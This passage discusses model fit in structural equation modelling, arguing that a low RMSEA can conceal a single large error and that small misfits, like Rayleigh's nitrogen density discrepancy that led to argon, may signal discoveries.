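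Some psychologists object to excusing any misfit. According to Kenny, Barrett wants researchers to interpret only chi-squared, because other fit indices let them claim that a misspecified model is not a bad one. Newsom describes a small minority, associated with Hayduk and colleagues, who hold that a model with a significant chi-squared is incorrect and that researchers should correct or discard it.

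A low RMSEA can conceal a large mistake. With 50 degrees of freedom and 200 people, an RMSEA of 0.05 corresponds to about 25 units of excess chi-squared. Many negligible errors could add up to that, but so could a single missing link between two variables, if its estimated strength were five standard errors from zero. Researchers should look at the individual residuals before deciding that the misfit is tolerable.

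A misfit that is harmless in practice may be the first sign of a discovery, as the misfit in Mercury's orbit was. In the early 1890s, the physicist Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen taken from the air was about 0.5% denser than nitrogen made from chemical compounds. Most chemists could have ignored such a small difference in their calculations. Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay traced it to an unknown gas, argon, which makes up nearly 1% of the atmosphere.

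Although this is a reason to investigate a misfit, an analyst can keep using the model within a stated tolerance in the meantime, and can publish its chi-squared, degrees of freedom, sample size and residuals so that people with other purposes can judge it for themselves. Nobody can pursue every misfit in a large data set, and many have dull causes, such as the probable rounding in the Egyptian skull measurements. The misfits most worth pursuing are those that persist when researchers change the method of measurement. For example, Rayleigh prepared nitrogen from several compounds, and each time it was lighter than nitrogen from the air.
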